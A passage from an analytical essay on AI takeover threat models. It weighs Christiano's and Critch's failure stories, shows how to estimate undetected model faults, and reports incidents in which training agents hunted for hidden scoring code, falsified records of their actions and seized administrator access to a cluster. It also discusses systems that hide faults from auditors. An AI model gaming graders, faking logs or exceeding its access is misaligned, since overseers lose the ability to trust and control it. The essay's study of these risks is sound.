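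Christiano described the danger as overfitting to the problems people can correct. In his most extreme example, AI systems take over North Korea, people see that this is terrible, and developers add it to the training data as an example of what not to do. The systems might learn that any future takeover attempt has to be bigger. He therefore hoped developers would keep such an event out of training and treat it as evidence about their methods.

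OpenAI's review of the July incident found a training failure that had gone unnoticed until then. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for stopping when a task is broken.

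Those graders might teach agents to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the graders miss, which METR had warned could result from penalizing detected cheating. Developers can tell which has happened only if they keep some checks out of training.

The July evidence on this question is mixed. Many agents aimed to alter the records of their own actions, and some made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and the agents did not yet seem to be trying to disguise their written reasoning.

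### How much a repaired failure proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that repairs to AI systems, which work now, will fall behind once people can no longer follow what the systems do. This is roughly Christiano's view. The alternative is that people will go on finding and repairing failures in time. Both views predict that companies will notice and repair most faults in today's chatbots, so seeing one more repair should hardly change the 30%.

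The table uses invented probabilities to show how much different observations should matter.

| Observation | Probability if correction keeps up | Probability if it later falls behind | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice and repair one early failure | 95% | 90% | 28.9% |
| They do so ten times, each independent of the others | 59.9% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| Repairs still hold once systems are too complex for people to check directly | 80% | 30% | 13.8% |

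By Bayes' rule, the first figure is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.289. Ten repairs appear to be substantial evidence only because the calculation treats them as independent. They come from a few companies in the same few years and involve systems that people can still mostly understand. All ten test the same early stage, on which the two views agree, so together they are little more evidence than one.

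The third observation would be much more informative but is hard to make. If people can't check the systems directly, they need some other way to tell that the repairs are still working. An absence of complaints is not enough, because the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's 2019 story also make themselves useful and look harmless at first.

People found and contained the failure in the Hugging Face incident, as both views predict. But it grew for weeks inside the network of a company that was looking for dangerous behaviour, and staff who saw parts of it did not recognize what they were seeing. That is somewhat more likely if correction is already struggling to keep up, so the incident, unlike a routine repair, is some evidence against the critics.

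### Estimating the faults nobody found

Another weakness of a record of known failures is that it includes only those somebody noticed, so it would look equally reassuring however many went unnoticed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, since they never see all the fish. They mark and release one catch, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

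The same method works for faults in an AI system. Suppose two teams audit a model independently. The first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%, so it probably finds about 60% of all faults. If its 30 are 60% of the total, there are about 50:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different faults, which leaves about 4 of the estimated 50 unseen. The teams' success rates give the same answer. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 faults, or 80%, and the second found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. A fault therefore escapes both teams with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and 8% of 50 is 4. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about 3, so there could plausibly be anywhere from none to about ten unseen faults.

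This would be good news for the critics, since the teams would have found more than nine tenths of the faults. But the method assumes that every fault is equally likely to turn up in an audit, and that finding it in one audit doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. Suppose the model has 50 more faults that appear only when nobody is testing it. Neither team can find these, however many there are, so the results are still 40, 30 and 24. The estimate is still 50 faults with 4 unseen, when there are actually 100 with 54 unseen.

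Less extreme cases produce the same kind of error. Teams that use similar tools tend to find the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. More audits help only if they use different methods.

An influence-seeking system like the one Christiano described in 2019 would have exactly this kind of hidden fault, because it survives by behaving well under inspection. The estimate is therefore useful for ordinary bugs and flattery, which models have no reason to hide from auditors, but useless for the failures that matter most in Part II. Auditors can plant known faults to see how many they catch, but the system isn't trying to hide those faults either.

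The two investigations of the July incident were not independent audits in this sense. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, and drew on their findings for its own report. About 7% of those transcripts contained small-scale falsified records of what an agent had done, which would mislead any investigator who relied on the same files. According to Fortune, OpenAI had also asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training and the following week, when agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

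METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers who would study what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. According to The Decoder, it had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared log would show whether the same failure returns after each repair, which is better evidence than a count of repairs, but it could include only the incidents that somebody had noticed.

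## Claims the authors dropped or changed without saying so

Authors also change their minds without saying so. People who look for such changes tend to find too many, because authors leave claims out for many reasons. A claim counts as dropped here only if its author returned to the same question, had reason to repeat the claim, and did not.

Richard Ngo retracted part of his 2021 post in a note saying what he no longer believed. Christiano wrote of "influence-seeking" in 2019 and of "takeover" in 2023, but he was mostly restating the same claim in new words. He published little between 2024 and the autumn of 2026, but silence doesn't count as dropping a claim.

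This section calls a change unannounced if the later text doesn't mention it. Christiano may have explained his changes in the long interviews he gave in 2023 and 2026, and Critch may have explained his on a podcast in late 2024.

### How long the slow stage lasts

In a Vox article on *What failure looks like*, Dylan Matthews interpreted Part I as ending in human irrelevance. Carl Shulman blamed Christiano's phrasing in a 2019 exchange with him. Shulman wrote that readers came away thinking that no robot armies seize control in these stories, when the AI systems would end up with military force that even a united humanity could not resist. Matthews had also read "influence" as social influence, like the kind a founder needs with investors. Christiano agreed that the word probably gave people the wrong idea and said he should change it. He considered control of the military a central example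 of influence.

Christiano was less willing to put armies in the foreground. He expected people to lose soon after losing became possible, and thought there were easier ways to lose than a clean war. He also thought that stressing the war might make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman replied that AI would control the means of coercion either way, and that saying so helps people understand where the story ends. Christiano conceded that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but stood by his example of a general whose order nobody carries out.

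They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano did not think robot armies were a short-term concern there, because developers could train systems to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Society could still go badly wrong while the videos looked fine. Shulman reminded him that Christiano had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that he had been describing a problem, not the most likely outcome. He expected people to succeed at alignment, so he thought the most realistic failures were near misses, in which people had at least learned to prevent crude tampering. He said most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages where a weaker AI could notice something wrong and give a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

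Christiano raised the question of duration himself. He thought AI capable of catastrophe would probably arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosively fast technological change, so a bad situation would get worse quickly. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. If a vast structure were collecting the sun's energy by 2050, people might not much care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He considered the last sentence of Part I, about the time when "we spread through the stars", the most misleading. When Shulman pressed him on how much time would pass between the loss of control and a robot takeover, he suggested something like a year.

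Shulman then argued that a partial loss of control would not last. If people have fairly well aligned AI, he said, they will use it to make better aligned AI and undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they can no longer undo such harms, they will lose nearly all control. He could imagine only one mixed outcome, a geographical split in which, for example, AI systems ruled the United States and China while Japan's assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

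Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this last argument. A later reader who wanted an answer from him offered a partial reply. Somewhat aligned systems might pursue the wrong goal when people ask them to solve alignment, so it is safest to use only solutions that people can check. But where people can check the solutions, supervising the systems would have been fairly easy anyway.

Shulman's argument implies that the middle state will end, but not how soon. An unstable arrangement can last for decades if the pressure to change it is weak. The claim that the slow stage would be short depends more on Christiano's premise that technology would be advancing extremely fast by then.

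Christiano qualified the claim about duration openly, more than three years before ChatGPT, but he did not correct the post. In 2025, Part I still ended with the sentence about the stars, and Part II still used the word "influence". His second story, in April 2021, allowed about three years between a somewhat strange world and the end, consistent with what he had told Shulman.

In the introduction to his 2019 post, Christiano also wrote that if AI advanced fast enough, the basic problems would be much the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". His 2026 account begins inside an AI company, because by then he thought research might soon accelerate sharply. His view of the most likely setting had changed, but the change followed from the condition he had stated in 2019.

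### Influence-seeking by selection

In 2019 Christiano argued that training searches through many policies and that "any influence-seeking policies we stumble across would also score well". A commenter used the boat-racing program to ask why a system with a badly specified goal would bother to fool its overseers. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerged "by virtue of selection within that process", and less about developers specifying a goal for which influence turned out to be useful.

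In his 2023 talk, Christiano began with a route much closer to the one he had set aside. He said that developers reward systems for measured results, and that joining together to take power from people may be "an effective strategy" for earning high rewards. He then restated the 2019 argument as deceptive alignment, in which a system "cares about some other arbitrary thing" and scores well to protect it.

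Christiano therefore kept the claim about selection, but his story no longer depends on it alone. The emphasis clearly changed, though the order of the talk makes the change look larger than it was. An earlier speaker had covered deceptive alignment that day, which gave Christiano a reason to be brief, and he called both routes plausible. In September 2026 he again warned about agents that developers train to get as much reward as they can. The change probably dates from April 2021, when he published a story in which the rewards alone lead to catastrophe, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

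### Whether the two parts are separate

Christiano said in 2019 that he would tell the story "in two parts", one about proxies and one about influence-seeking, but in Part II he wrote that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

By about early 2022, he was saying that misaligned power-seeking was "the main way the problem is locked in". On that view, the catastrophic version of Part I has no separate ending. In the 2023 talk, he said his two routes to takeover were "connected". He made this change openly in a comment, which a reader has since copied under the original post.

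One commenter who liked the original story disagreed with him, finding it odd to explain deception by a scheming system with plans for power when human feedback training already rewards answers that fool people. On this view, Part I needs fewer assumptions, and any power-seeking comes from the market, because firms whose systems deceive people profitably will grow. That is a reasonable case for keeping the parts separate, though it reintroduces power-seeking as economic selection.

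A related claim did change without acknowledgment. In 2019, Christiano told Shulman that the only reason for people to worry about their AI killing everyone was that inner alignment might fail and leave it with some other goal. In the 2021 story and the 2023 talk, a system that pursues exactly what its training rewarded may also join in seizing power.

His reason for reassurance also changed. In 2019 he trusted that overseers would see hints of tampering and give a low reward. In 2023 he did not know whether a low reward would teach a system to behave well or to hide its bad behaviour, but he did not present this as a correction of his earlier view. This is the strongest case of an unannounced change among his claims, though he had allowed for it by saying that the protection would eventually fail.

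### Whether anyone intends the production web's harm

Critch introduced the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* as one of several stories in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In 2023 Critch and Russell used it to illustrate harm for which "no one in particular is primarily responsible". The later statement is nearly the same but is about responsibility rather than causes.

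In 2021 comments, Critch explained how companies could do such harm while obeying their owners. Christiano had asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. Critch imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, even if the machine warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to strike a deal.

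He also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. Even a system that is 99.99% aligned may be unsafe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In this version, the harm comes from people failing to bargain, even though they would all prefer a different outcome.

Critch gave a different reason in 2024. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the version of his healthcare essay addressed to the effective altruism community, he wrote that he expects extinction by this route because he expects an "increasingly powerful fraction of humans to be okay with that". He calls this attitude successionism. In some forms it goes further, and he wrote that for people who think humanity is harmful or evil, "destroying humanity may be actively desirable".

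In the essay, he refers readers to both earlier versions as accounts of the same process but does not mention that the explanation has changed. The change matters a lot in practice, because a treaty between companies would help boards that all want to slow down, but people who welcome the outcome have no reason to sign one.

Critch's 2024 essay drops the claim that nobody wants the harm, though he had good reason to repeat it if he still held it. The two accounts still overlap. In 2024 he lists selfishness and short-sightedness among the attitudes that can lead to successionism, with tobacco and oil companies as examples, and people like that would fit easily into the 2021 story. In 2021 he had also said that humanity was on a "slippery slope" towards losing sight of its basic goals.

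It partly returned the following year. In the taxonomy Critch wrote with Jacob Tsimerman, nobody in the story closest to the production web aims to kill, though many people accept the deaths as a side effect of progress. Critch may have moved between two views, or he may think both kinds of future are possible. The second seems likelier because the taxonomy has separate categories for deliberate killing.

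### Avoiding end-to-end optimization

End-to-end optimization means training a whole system on its final result, instead of building it from parts that people can understand and check one by one. In 2019 Christiano wrote that avoiding it "may help prevent the emergence of influence-seeking behaviors", because people would understand the system's reasoning better and have more control over it. But he immediately added that once influence-seeking patterns exist, a messy world of many interacting systems gives them more ways to spread.

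He did not repeat this advice in the 2023 talk, where he expected that developers would feel pressure to train on outcomes because the world would be too complicated for people to follow. The omission doesn't show that he had given up on the remedy, because he told the audience that there was a lot one might do, "none of which I'm going to touch on". He had no reason to mention this remedy in particular, so the claim fails the second condition of the rule.

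The little evidence about Christiano's views on remedies at that time suggests that he still wanted people to understand how AI systems reason. On 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, he debated alignment in writing with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their countermeasures worked. He saw a better than even chance of studying deceptive alignment in the same way if it turned out to be a real problem. He also argued that most plausible approaches to alignment let researchers check their progress as they go, and gave as an example a method that relies on understanding a model's internals. That is a different way to understand a system's reasoning from building the system out of parts. Whether he still recommends avoiding end-to-end optimization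 is unknown.

### Looking back at the original stories

Christiano's clearest corrections are in replies to other people's comments. Under the 2019 post, a reader asked whether he still thought its two problems were the most important ones if people failed to solve intent alignment, and he doesn't seem to have replied. He introduced the scenario in his 2023 talk as the single most likely route to catastrophe but did not compare it with his 2019 version. Critch's 2024 essay links to his previous accounts but does not review them. Someone who has read only the original posts could therefore easily attribute to both men views they have since qualified.

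| Claim | First statement | Latest statement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow stage is long | 2019: it seems to last until people "spread through the stars" | 2021: about three years from a somewhat strange world to the end | Qualified openly in 2019; strong evidence |
| Influence-seeking arises by selection among policies | 2019: such policies "would also score well" | 2026: agents trained to get as much reward as they can may seek power | Kept in 2023, but no longer the only route; unannounced; moderate evidence |
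| Parts I and II are separate | 2019: a story "in two parts" | 2023: "They're connected" | Changed openly, in a comment; strong evidence |
| Only an inner alignment failure should make people fear that AI will kill everyone | 2019, in a comment to Shulman | 2023: seizing power may be the best way to get reward | Reversed by 2021; unannounced; fairly strong evidence |
| No one intends the production web's harm | 2021: "no single source" of agency is the cause | 2025: nobody aims to kill, but many accept the deaths | Dropped in 2024 and partly restored; unannounced; moderate evidence |
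| Avoiding end-to-end optimization would help | 2019: it "may help" | 2023: all remedies set aside | Not shown to be dropped |
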